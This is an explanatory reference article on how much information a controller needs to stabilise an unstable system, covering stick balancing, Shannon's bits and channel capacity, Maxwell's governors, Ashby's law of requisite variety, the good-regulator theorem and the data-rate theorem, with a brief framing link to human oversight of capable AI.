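# How much information a controller needs to keep a system stable, from engineering to the oversight of AI

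## What does it mean for a controller to run short of information?

In control engineering, an unstable system drifts away from its intended condition unless something keeps correcting it. A controller can correct it only by learning the system's state faster than the system's motion makes old information useless. An unstable system therefore has an information threshold, a rate or quality of information below which no controller, however powerful or well designed, can keep it stable. The idea has roots in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals, and in the law of requisite variety, which ties a regulator's success to the range of responses it has. For linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, the data-rate theorem gives the threshold as an exact number of bits. Aircraft, nuclear reactors and human operators face related limits, and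 some writers on AI safety argue that people overseeing highly capable AI systems do too.

### A stick on a hand

Anyone who balances a stick upright on an open palm is part of a feedback loop. The eyes detect the stick's lean, the brain works out a correction, and the hand moves, which changes the lean the eyes detect next. In their textbook on feedback, Åström and Murray call this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation the central concept in control. Actuation is the physical action, carried out by a muscle, a motor or a valve.

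Engineers call the system under control the plant. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016), the plant is the stick and the arm that carries it, and the controller is the brain. The plant's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determine how it will behave: the stick's angle, how fast the angle is changing, and the position and speed of the hand. A draught that tips the stick is a disturbance, and errors in what the eyes pick up are sensor noise. The delay is the time between a change in the stick's lean and the hand's response. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical value, most of it due to vision.

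A stick hanging from the fingers needs no such attention, because gravity pulls it back towards the vertical. Gravity pulls an upright stick further from the vertical, and pulls harder the further it leans. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) points out that he can easily balance a long stick in front of a room full of people, finds a shorter one harder, and cannot balance a very short one at all. Shorter sticks are harder to balance because they fall faster. If all the mass is at the tip, a small lean grows exponentially at a rate of √(g/L) per second, where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length. The lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds for a one-metre stick, and in half that time for a 25-centimetre one.

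### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

The simplest model of a plant has a state of one number, x, which measures how far the plant is from where it should be. At each time step the plant follows the rule

x(next) = a·x + u

where u is the controller's correction and a is a fixed number, the growth factor. Suppose that x starts at 1 and the controller does nothing, so that u = 0.

| Step | x when a = 0.5 | x when a = 2 |
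|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 32 |

The plant with a = 0.5 gets rid of the error by itself, while the plant with a = 2 multiplies it by 32 in five steps. The same difference appears when disturbances keep arriving. Åström and Murray define a system as stable if bounded disturbances give bounded errors. If a disturbance adds 1 to x at every step, starting from x = 0, then x in the first plant goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2 and never passes it. In the second plant, x goes through 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 and keeps growing without limit.

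Most plants have a state made up of several numbers, but the same reasoning applies. A linear plant usually has directions in its state along which each step multiplies an error by a fixed factor, called an eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue's magnitude is above 1, errors along that direction grow, and the direction is called an unstable mode. An eigenvalue of −2 is as unstable as 2, but the error changes sign at each step as it grows. In the one-number model, the only eigenvalue is a itself.

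A real stick moves continuously, but it behaves like a stepwise plant for a controller that measures it at regular intervals. If errors grow at a rate r per second and the controller measures every h seconds, the growth factor between measurements is e^(rh). The one-metre stick, measured every 0.22 seconds, has a growth factor of 2. An uncorrected error of one millimetre along its unstable mode reaches 32 millimetres in just over a second.

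### Bits, entropy and channel capacity

The bit, the unit for measuring what a controller learns, comes from the theory of telephone and telegraph lines. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the mathematician Claude Shannon set aside what messages mean and treated each one as a choice from a set of possible messages. A choice between two equally likely possibilities carries one bit. A switch with two stable positions can store one bit, and each further switch doubles the number of combinations, so N switches store N bits. A teletype machine with 32 symbols sends five bits with every symbol, because halving 32 possibilities five times leaves one.

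Outcomes are often not equally likely. For those cases, Shannon defined entropy, a measure of how uncertain one is before learning the outcome. Information is whatever reduces this uncertainty. The formula for entropy is −Σ p·log₂(p), which multiplies each outcome's probability p by the base-2 logarithm of p, adds up the results and reverses the sign. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only 0.08 bits, since one can nearly always guess the result.

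The same measure applies to the position of a stick's tip. If the tip is equally likely to be in any one-millimetre slot of an eight-millimetre range, the uncertainty is three bits. If the range doubles to sixteen millimetres, the uncertainty is four bits. Each doubling of the range adds one bit.

A channel is whatever carries the message, such as a wire, a radio link or an optic nerve. Its capacity is the highest rate at which a suitable code can send information through it with errors as rare as one likes. Shannon's example is a link that sends 1,000 binary digits per second, of which noise flips one in a hundred. Its capacity is 919 bits per second, less than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the errors' positions are unknown at the receiving end. The amount to subtract from 1,000 is the entropy of the errors, which is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits per second. If noise makes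 every received digit a coin toss, half of them are still right by luck, but the link carries no information. When information is sent faster than capacity, the remaining uncertainty about the message is at least as large as the excess over capacity.

### Why one answer per step only holds the line

Suppose a controller for the plant with a = 2 knows only that x lies between −1 and 1. Before it acts, it gets the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether x is above zero. If the answer is yes, x lies between 0 and 1. The plant's next step stretches that range to run from 0 to 2, and a correction of u = −1 shifts it to run from −1 to 1. If the answer is no, a correction of u = +1 also returns the range to −1 to 1. The answer halves the range and the plant doubles it, so the controller ends the step with as much uncertainty as it had at the start. It can keep x between −1 and 1 indefinitely this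 way, but it can't drive x to zero.

With an answer only every second step, the range doubles twice for each time it halves. After ten steps it is 32 times as wide. With two answers per step, the range halves each step and x approaches zero.

The correction u shifts the range without changing its width. A stronger motor allows a larger shift, and a better algorithm allows a better-chosen one, but only another answer narrows the range. A stronger motor or a better algorithm therefore cannot make up for missing answers.

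Logarithms turn this doubling and halving into addition and subtraction. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, gives a rule of thumb: at each step the controller's uncertainty rises by at least the logarithm of a, minus the information it has received. The logarithm is one bit when a = 2, two bits when a = 4, and about 0.58 bits when a = 1.5. To keep uncertainty bounded, incoming information must match this growth on average over the long run. The one-metre stick's errors double about four and a half times a second, so by this rule its controller needs at least four and a half bits per second.

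A plant can obey a fixed rule and still keep producing something new for the controller to learn. *Control Capacity* (2017) describes the plant in data-rate results as a source of uncertainty, much like one of Shannon's message sources, and the critical rate as the rate at which the plant generates that uncertainty. Binary notation shows where the uncertainty comes from. Doubling a number moves all its binary digits one place to the left, so a detail of the starting position that was too small to matter determines, a few steps later, whether the plant falls left or right. With a = 2, exactly one such digit becomes large enough to matter at each step.

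John Baillieul (1999), in *Feedback Designs for Controlling Device Arrays with Communication Channel Bandwidth Constraints*, studied the most limited controller of this kind, which has only two commands, a push to the left and a push to the right of fixed size. He found that it can hold the state within a fixed interval if the growth factor is below 2, but fails if the factor is above 2. The size of the push does not affect this threshold. With a growth factor of 1.5, pushes of size 1 keep the state between −2 and 2, and pushes of size 2 widen the interval to between −4 and 4. With a growth factor of 3, no push of any fixed size can keep the state within a fixed interval. Baillieul headed his remark on this "Control information versus control authority", where authority is the engineers' word for the strength of the available corrections.

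The count of one answer per step leaves out disturbances. Suppose an unseen push of up to 0.1 either way reaches the plant with a = 2 at every step. The controller's answer still cancels the doubling, but the range now widens by 0.2 per step without limit. Allowing three possible answers instead of two (left, middle or right) stops this, and the range settles at a width of 0.6. Random disturbances with no fixed bound lead to a similar requirement. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) cites a proof by Nair and Evans that a controller which sorts the state into fewer than |a| + 1 bins cannot keep the average squared error bounded. At a = 2, that again means three bins. Nair and Evans also showed that an average of about log₂ a bits per step is enough if the number of bins can vary between steps, so disturbances rule out using two bins at every step but leave the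 required average rate about the same.

Even then, the controller has only enough information to keep the state within limits. Baillieul calls his own bound crude because it doesn't account for how quickly or smoothly the plant responds. A fast, smooth response requires a great deal more data.

### Force, delay and information

People can also lose control of an unstable system because they have too little force. Suppose the controller of the plant with a = 2 knows x perfectly but can make no correction larger than 1. From x = 0.9 it can bring the plant back to zero, through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. From x = 1.1, even with the largest correction at every step, x grows to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6, and it keeps growing. As Stein states, no controller whose corrections are limited in size can stabilize an unstable system from every starting point. Stick balancers meet this limit when their arm can reach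 no further. Debnath, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Pole balancing on the fingertip*, included the arm's reach in a mathematical model of the task. In their simulations, the stick fell within one to two seconds once the fingertip could travel no further.

Too much delay is a different failure. If the controller for the plant with a = 2 sees x three steps late, a disturbance of size 1 grows to 8 before the controller can respond. Leong and Doyle suggest a way to see the effect of delay without equipment. If you hold your head still and shake a hand in front of your eyes, the hand blurs, but it looks sharper if you hold it still and shake your head equally fast. The same muscles move the eyes in both cases, so strength cannot explain the difference. The eyes follow a moving hand by slow visual tracking, whereas a much faster reflex steadies them when the head moves.

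A strong, quick controller can still fail if it has too little information. Leong and Doyle report that a stick becomes much harder to balance when the person looks at a low point on it and can't see the rest. It is even harder than balancing a shorter stick while looking at the tip. The person's arm and reaction time are the same, and only the visual information about the stick has changed. Debnath and colleagues model a similar gap as a dead zone, a range of small angles that the balancer can't perceive because depth is hard to judge. They argue that this dead zone explains why 70 to 80 percent of falls are forwards or backwards rather than to the side.

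These shortages make one another worse. Leong and Doyle prove that, even for someone who watches the best point on the stick, any controller must amplify sensor noise at some frequency by a factor of at least e to the power of delay times growth rate. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the factor is about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre and about 6.5 for one of 25 centimetres. A visual error that would be harmless without delay can therefore make a short stick fall. A weak actuator can also slow the response. Stein notes that when an actuator can change its output only at a limited rate, large corrections lag behind their commands, which reduces the available bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the loop responds reliably.

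This reference is mainly about shortages of information, and it covers force and delay where they change how much information a controller needs. Shannon observed that codes which come close to a channel's capacity generally need long delays at both the transmitter and the receiver, because they work on long stretches of message at a time. Someone reading a telegram can wait, but a controller balancing a stick has less time because the stick keeps falling during the delay.

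## Where did the idea come from?

### Governors and late corrections

Engineers encountered unstable feedback loops about eighty years before Shannon defined the bit. These loops were in governors, which keep a steam engine's speed nearly constant while its load and steam supply vary. In James Watt's design, weighted arms turn with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to *Feedback Control*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois.

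In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, worked out when a governor steadies an engine and when it makes the engine shake. After a disturbance, the error in speed can grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing with growing amplitude or swing with shrinking amplitude. A good governor allows only the errors that shrink. Increasing a governor's power beyond a certain limit generally turns the error into "an oscillating and jerking motion" that grows until the governor can move no further. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable power. As it was adjusted to act faster, it began to dance and the engine's main shaft began to jerk.

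For Jenkin's governor, Maxwell found that the motion is stable only if

(F/M + Y/B) · Y/B > G/B

where M is the inertia of the engine and B the inertia of the governor's moving piece. F measures how hard an error in speed pushes that piece, Y is the drag on it, and G is the braking force it applies for each unit it moves. If M, B, F and Y all equal 1, the engine is stable with G below 2 and swings ever more widely with G above 2. Doubling the drag raises the limit on G from 2 to 6, which is why Maxwell recommended hanging a weight from the governor in a thick liquid. He could solve the problem completely only for fairly simple machines. Edward Routh found the general criterion in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent one independently in 1895.

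Maxwell wrote that inventors of governors generally ignored these motions because they considered only how the machine was designed to act. Their designs also differed in how precisely they held the speed. Watt's device, which Maxwell called a moderator, always leaves a small error because the valve stays partly closed only while the engine runs a little fast. A governor in Maxwell's strict sense keeps adding resistance while the speed is too high, so the engine returns to exactly its normal speed. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation explains that, in modern terms, such a governor also responds to the integral of the error, which is its running total. This total is still positive when the speed returns to normal, so the governor keeps braking and the engine slows too far.

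Few people noticed Maxwell's paper until the mathematician Norbert Wiener drew attention to it in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). Wiener took the field's name from the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the root of "governor". He had become interested in feedback through wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), he and his colleagues Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow described patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings further with each correction until the water spills. The three men compared this to a machine with undamped feedback.

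Late corrections can cause such swings even in a plant whose errors don't grow by themselves. Suppose that a = 1, so an error stays the same size without correction, and that the controller tries to cancel the whole error but measures x two steps late. After a disturbance of size 1, x goes through 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4, and the swings keep widening. If the controller cancels only a quarter of the error it measures, x settles towards zero. The first controller's measurements are exact, but it fails because it corrects too strongly for errors that are two steps old. Neither this example nor Maxwell's governor provides a way to measure how much information a controller needs.

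### Ashby's game

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) used counting to measure how much information a controller needs. He thought of a regulator as a barrier that protects something from disturbances. Given two heated water baths, he would buy the one whose temperature record gave no clue to the heat and cold that had reached it. A good automatic pilot likewise keeps passengers from knowing whether it is gusty outside.

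Ashby modeled regulation as a game. A disturbance determines the row of a table, the regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always get outcome a by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, it can still get a against disturbances 1 and 2, but disturbance 3 leads to b or c, so at least two different outcomes will occur. A regulator with only α has no influence, and all three outcomes occur.

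No outcome appears twice in the same column of this table, so using the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. If there are r disturbances and c responses, at most c disturbances can lead to the same outcome, so there must be at least r/c outcomes. Another of Ashby's tables has nine disturbances and three responses, so no strategy could reduce the number of outcomes below three.

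Variety is Ashby's word for the number of distinct possibilities, which he usually gave as a logarithm. In that form, the law of requisite variety is a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

With eight disturbances and two responses, the minimum variety of outcomes is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. Ashby's slogan for this was "variety can destroy variety". He also proved a version that uses entropy instead of counts, for disturbances that keep arriving and are not equally likely. In that version, any randomness in the regulator's response to a given disturbance raises the minimum, because that part of the regulator's variety does not reduce the variety of outcomes.

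Ashby's law allows for protection that needs no information. If each response leads to the same outcome for k different disturbances, the minimum variety in outcomes falls by log k. With eight disturbances, two responses and k = 2, the minimum is one bit instead of two. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which reduces the effect of blows and bites to almost nothing without detecting any of them. A fencer without armour, by contrast, has to watch the opponent and answer each thrust with the right parry.

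### The link to Shannon

Ashby tied his law to the tenth theorem in Shannon's paper. Shannon imagined an observer who sees both what went into a noisy link and what came out, and who sends corrections to the receiving end over a second link. To remove all but a tiny fraction of the errors, the second link needs a capacity at least equal to the uncertainty the noise creates. In Shannon's example, where one digit in a hundred is wrong, the required capacity is 81 bits per second.

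Ashby compared regulation to correcting a noisy message. Disturbance corresponds to the noise, and the regulator to the link that carries the corrections. The message to protect is constancy, which has zero entropy because it never changes. A regulator can therefore remove no more disturbance than it can carry as information. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn (1993) describe this correspondence as an isomorphism, a one-to-one match in structure, and extend it to the second law of thermodynamics.

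One of the book's exercises applies the limit to a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the enemy's ten million. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. Ashby argued in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a 1958 paper that Springer reprinted in 1991, that this kind of limit is likely to determine which strategies are possible for very complex systems.

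The law's status as a law is open to dispute. Ashby wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns only how letters can be arranged in a table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. The arithmetic is certain, but which table describes a given system is a factual question. If a system absorbs many disturbances by itself, its regulator needs little variety. Ashby was less careful about this when he wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He didn't count the disturbances, or how many of them German society would have absorbed without Hitler.

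### Beer's filters and amplifiers

The British management theorist Stafford Beer built much of his work in the 1970s on Ashby's law. A company's customers, suppliers and competitors can do far more than its staff can respond to one by one, and the staff can do far more than a manager can follow. Beer concluded that a manager has to attenuate, or filter, incoming variety through summaries, averages and reports of exceptions. The manager also has to amplify outgoing variety by delegating, training people and setting rules that let one decision settle many cases. Beer called the design of these filters and amplifiers variety engineering.

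Stafford Beer tried the approach on a national scale in Chile between 1971 and 1973, in a project called Cybersyn. State-owned factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and software looked for statistically unusual changes so that managers could ignore the rest.

A filter of this kind can save a lot of capacity. Suppose a manager is responsible for 1,000 daily figures, each with a 1 percent chance of being abnormal. A yes-or-no report on every figure takes 1,000 bits. A list of the abnormal ones takes only about 100 bits on a typical day, because there are about ten of them and identifying each takes ten bits. The list identifies every abnormal figure, but it doesn't show how abnormal each one is or which normal figures are drifting. If those differences call for different responses, the manager has lost information that delegation downstream can't restore. *An Introduction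 to Cybernetics* contains a test for such simplifications. An observer can treat several states as one and still predict the system only if all of them lead next to states that the observer also treats as one.

### What a regulator has to receive

In Ashby's game the regulator detects each disturbance before it responds, but many real regulators detect only its effects. Roger Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, distinguished the two cases and related the success of each to the information that passes between the regulator and the system it opposes. A cause-controlled regulator detects the disturbance itself and can in principle be perfect if its channel has enough capacity. An error-controlled regulator detects the disturbance only through its effect on what the regulator protects, so some error must occur before it can act, and the outcome's entropy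 can't fall to zero. It works best when disturbances follow a pattern it can exploit.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes two ways a cow regulates its temperature. If its blood cools, a centre in the brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. In a stream of ice-cold air, however, the brain's temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already signalled the cold. Conant and Ashby call the first method, error control, "primitive" and treat it as a reserve.

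That judgement does not hold for unstable plants. Suppose a controller of the plant with a = 2 detects every disturbance as it arrives but never measures x. If its estimate of one disturbance is off by a thousandth of a unit, the error exceeds one unit ten steps later. A controller can stabilize such a plant only by observing the error, directly or through its effects, and correcting it repeatedly.

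### Must a good regulator be a model?

The main result of the 1970 paper is a theorem now better known for its title than its content. Conant and Ashby consider a system that is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds to each state and may choose its response partly at random. The state and response together determine the outcome. They define the best regulator as one that makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.

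In their proof, Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that responds to the same state in different ways that lead to different outcomes. It could instead always choose the response that leads to whichever of those outcomes is more common overall. The outcomes would then be more predictable, so the original regulator was not the best. The best regulators can vary their response to a state only where this doesn't affect the outcome, and the simplest of them don't vary it at all. These simplest regulators follow a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model.

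Readers usually take the title of Conant and Ashby's paper to mean much more than the theorem proves. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some of the best regulators are not models, though they consider those needlessly complex. Their definition of a model is also very weak. If bolting a door gives the same safe outcome in every kind of weather, a regulator that always bolts the door satisfies the theorem, though nobody would call it a model of the weather. Baillieul's two-command controller also qualifies, although it registers only which side of zero the plant is on. Low-entropy outcomes need not be good, since a heater that holds a bedroom at exactly 50°C makes the temperature perfectly predictable. The proof also lets the regulator's response depend on the system's true state, so the theorem doesn't show how much information a regulator needs to determine that state.

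Later writers reached stronger conclusions by requiring more of the regulator. In the mid-1970s the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems. Under this principle, a controller that must cancel a persistent disturbance, even when the plant's properties shift slightly, must contain a copy of the dynamics that produce the disturbance. For a constant disturbance the copy is an integrator, a part that keeps a running total, as Maxwell's strict governors did. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a different fix. His regulator has only partial evidence about the system and must store a summary of that evidence before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough, the summary must preserve the probability of every state given the evidence, which is much closer to what people normally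 mean by a model. In *Requisite Complexity*, the physicist James Crutchfield revisits the 1970 paper in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory. He sees today's research on complex systems as a revival of Wiener's cybernetics.

### One bit learned, one bit removed

Hugo Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), addressed the question that the theorem leaves open. They compared feedback with open-loop control, in which the controller acts without observing the system, like someone who sets a throttle and walks away. Their bound is

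ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH(closed) is the entropy that a controller with feedback can remove from the system, and ΔH(open) is the most that open-loop control, which doesn't observe the system, can remove. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller C, which measures how much the controller's observation reduces uncertainty about the state. Each bit of information the controller gathers lets it remove at most one additional bit of entropy.

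Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, it achieves nothing, because the switch is still equally likely to be in either position. If it looks first and flips the switch only when it is at 1, the switch always ends at 0. The controller has then used one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty. If it also had a spring that pushed the switch to 0 from either position, it could remove the same bit without looking, and the spring would play the same role as Ashby's tortoise shell.

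Observation can also make each action more effective, and the bound has to allow for this. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of four positions, 0 to 3. One action moves 0 and 1 to 0 and leaves 2 and 3 where they are. The other moves 2 and 3 to 0, and moves 0 and 1 to 1 and 2. Without information, either action removes half a bit of uncertainty. A controller that knows which pair the system is in can always bring it to 0, so one bit of information raises the reduction from half a bit to two bits. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd measure ΔH(open) as the largest reduction that open-loop control can achieve. If that maximum covers every possible starting distribution, it is one bit here, because each action removes a full bit when the system starts in the right pair. The bound is then exactly two bits.

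Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. The original bound also covers only a single action by the controller. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a similar result for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback.

Touchette and Lloyd's last example comes close to an information threshold. The logistic map, x(next) = r·x·(1 − x), is chaotic for many values of r, and a controller can steer it by making small changes to r. In the chaotic range, each step stretches a small interval of possible values by a factor of 2^λ on average, where λ is the map's Lyapunov exponent in bits. Every control action therefore adds uncertainty, and the action that adds the least adds λ(min) bits. To keep x within a fixed interval, the controller must gather at least λ(min) bits per step. When λ(min)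 is 1, the controller needs one bit per step, as it does for the plant with a = 2.

### Disturbance that gets through and error that grows

Ashby's law doesn't include this stretching. In his game, whatever gets through in one round has no effect on the next. To see the difference, suppose that at each step a plant receives an unknown push, anywhere in a range 8 units wide. The controller then learns which of N equal parts of the total range contains x, and has one response for each part. The range left after the correction settles at 8/(N − a) if N is greater than a, and never settles otherwise.

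| Responses (N) | Remaining range, a = 0 | Remaining range, a = 0.5 | Remaining range, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | grows without limit |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 | grows without limit |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3 | 4 |

The column for a = 0 is Ashby's game, in which nothing carries over from one step to the next. Each extra response narrows the range, and a regulator with too few responses does a poor job but does not fail completely. When a = 0.5, half of each leftover error carries over, but the error never grows without limit. Control can fail completely only in the a = 2 column, when the regulator has too few responses.

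People who apply Ashby's law to new fields can easily miss that a system can be stable without being completely controlled. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies the law to AI agents, gives it as a condition for complete control, which requires a regulator with at least as much variety as its environment. A regulator with less variety has incomplete control, which may be perfectly tolerable. One of Ashby's own examples of a regulator is a cyclist trying to stay upright. His law limits how steady the ride can be, but how little the rider can see without falling off also depends on how fast a lean grows, which the data-rate theorem takes into account.

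## How much information does it take to hold an unstable system?

According to the data-rate theorem, a controller can keep a linear plant stable only if it receives bits faster than the plant's unstable modes multiply uncertainty. Control engineers worked this out between 1990 and 2004, starting from the problem of rounded measurements.

### From rounded measurements to bits per second

A digital controller never receives an exact measurement. A quantizer sorts each measurement into one of a limited number of bins and passes on only the bin's label, much as a thermometer might show only whole degrees. Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, found that no strategy using such measurements can bring every trajectory of an unstable plant to zero. Errors smaller than the finest bin all give the same label, so the controller can't correct them until they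 have grown. If the plant is not too unstable, a controller can still bring the state very close to zero and keep it there for a long time. Delchamps also found that ordinary linear feedback, which treats the label as the true measurement, makes the plant move chaotically. Each correction leaves a rounding error, which the plant magnifies before the next measurement.

Later in the 1990s, engineers began to study the link that carries the labels. Wong and Brockett (1997), in *Systems with Finite Communication Bandwidth Constraints*, asked how well an estimator can follow a plant's state over a digital link of limited capacity. In the second part (1999), they put a controller at the far end of the link. They had living and economic systems in mind as well as remotely controlled machines. They couldn't bring the state to zero either, so they defined a weaker goal, containability. A plant is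 containable if, for any region around zero, there is a smaller region such that a state starting in the smaller one never leaves the larger one.

Wong and Brockett found an exact condition for a plant with one unstable mode to be containable. If errors grow at a rate r per second, the link must carry at least 2r·log₂ e, or about 2.9r, bits per second. The factor of 2 arises because, in their protocol, the link carries a description of the state to the controller and then a command back to the plant, and the sensor takes no new measurement until the command has arrived.

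In the same year, Baillieul counted only one of these two trips and found a bound half as large, r·log₂ e. He was designing chips with as many as 10,000 microscopic valves and pistons that would have to share communication links. He called the number of bits per second needed to control a plant its "required attention", adapting a term from Brockett's work on controllers that change their commands as little as possible. He knew of no earlier measure of a system's complexity based on how much information must be sent to control it.

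Baillieul's bound was exact only for plants with one unstable mode. In 2004 Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, published versions for any number of modes and for plants with disturbances. *The Many Facets of Information in Networked Estimation and Control* (Franceschetti, Khojasteh and Win, 2023) describes these two papers as the starting point for much of the later research on control over networks.

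### The theorem and its conditions

For a plant that moves in steps, a controller can keep the state stable if the data rate R, in bits per step, satisfies

R > Σ log₂|λ|

where the sum covers every eigenvalue λ with a magnitude above 1. Below this sum, no controller can do it. A plant with eigenvalues 2, −1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step. The minus sign makes no difference, and the stable mode adds nothing. Some plants have unstable modes that swing as they grow. Mathematically, such a swing has a pair of complex eigenvalues, and both count towards the sum.

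For a plant that moves continuously and has one unstable mode, the condition is

R > r·log₂ e ≈ 1.44r

where R is now in bits per second and r is the growth rate per second, which Baillieul's paper calls a. The factor log₂ e only converts units, since an error that grows at rate r doubles 1.44r times a second. With several unstable modes, their growth rates add up.

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

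- The plant is linear, its rule doesn't change over time, and the designer knows the rule exactly.
- The actuators can influence every unstable mode, and the sensors can detect every one.
- The controller can make corrections of any size.
- The link delivers R bits at every step, with no errors, and the timing of messages carries no information.
- The encoder, which turns measurements into messages, and the controller can both remember the past and calculate without limit.
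- The encoder knows what corrections the controller has made.
- The starting state is uncertain, with its probability spread over a continuous range.
- Disturbances are absent, limited in size, or random with very large values sufficiently rare.

The last assumption determines what "stable" means. Without disturbances, the controller can bring the state to zero. When disturbances have a maximum size, as in Tatikonda and Mitter's version, the controller can keep the state within fixed limits. Random disturbances with no maximum will eventually push the state past any limit, so Nair and Evans asked only that the average squared state stay bounded. They assumed that the disturbance's size, raised to some power slightly above two, has a finite average. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that, for linear plants, similar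 methods give the same formula for different kinds of stability.

The assumption about timing is easy to overlook. Suppose a link can carry only a single pulse in each step, but the encoder can send it at any of eight agreed moments. The pulse always looks the same, but its arrival time gives the controller three bits. Franceschetti, in a review of control schemes that send messages only when certain events occur, compares this to the use of pauses in speech. Such schemes can stabilize a plant with very few transmitted bits, but they still need information, and the controller gets some of it from when each message arrives.

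### Why fewer bits are not enough

The proof that no controller can stabilize the plant with less information compares volumes. Suppose every mode is unstable and the controller knows only that the state starts somewhere in a region of volume V. The volume is a length for a plant with one state variable and an area for a plant with two. At each step, the plant multiplies the volume of any region by P, the product of the eigenvalues' magnitudes. A correction shifts the region but leaves its volume unchanged.

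After k steps at R bits per step, the controller has received one of at most 2^(Rk) sequences of messages. Each sequence corresponds to one piece of the starting region, the set of states that would produce it. The controller applies the same corrections to every state in a piece because it can't tell them apart.

Together the pieces fill the starting region, so the largest has a volume of at least V/2^(Rk). In the meantime, the plant has multiplied that volume by P^k. The controller is therefore left with a region whose volume is at least

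V·(P/2^R)^k

If 2^R is less than P, this volume grows without limit and no fixed region can hold it. The controller therefore needs 2^R to be at least P. Taking logarithms gives the sum in the theorem.

This calculation has to leave out stable modes. In a plant with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, the product of the eigenvalues is 1, so the region's area never changes. But the region becomes twice as long and half as wide at each step, and after ten steps it is 1,024 times as long. The proof therefore uses only the region's extent along the unstable modes, which here gives one bit per step.

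The volume argument shows that a controller with too few bits fails for some starting states. Victoria Kostina, Yuval Peres, Gireeja Ranade and Mark Sellke show in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that it fails for nearly all of them. For a plant with growth factor a and a controller that receives one of M symbols at each step, the probability of finding the state in a given interval after n steps is at most

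(M/a)^n · f · L

where L is the interval's length and f is the highest value of the starting state's probability density. Suppose that a = 3, M = 2 and the state is equally likely to start anywhere between −1 and 1, so that f = 0.5. After 20 steps, the probability that the state lies in any chosen interval of length 10 is at most 0.15 percent. The bound holds even if the encoder and the controller know all the disturbances in advance.

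The same paper shows why the starting state needs a probability density. The Cantor set is what remains of an interval after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. If the state starts at a random point in this set, one bit can specify whether it lies in the left or right third, so each bit reduces the range by a factor of three instead of two. One bit per step can therefore stabilize a plant with a growth factor of 2.9 and no disturbances, although the theorem's formula gives 1.54 bits. The volume argument doesn't apply because the Cantor set has a total length of zero. Few real plants have such gaps in their possible starting states, and ordinary noise would fill them.

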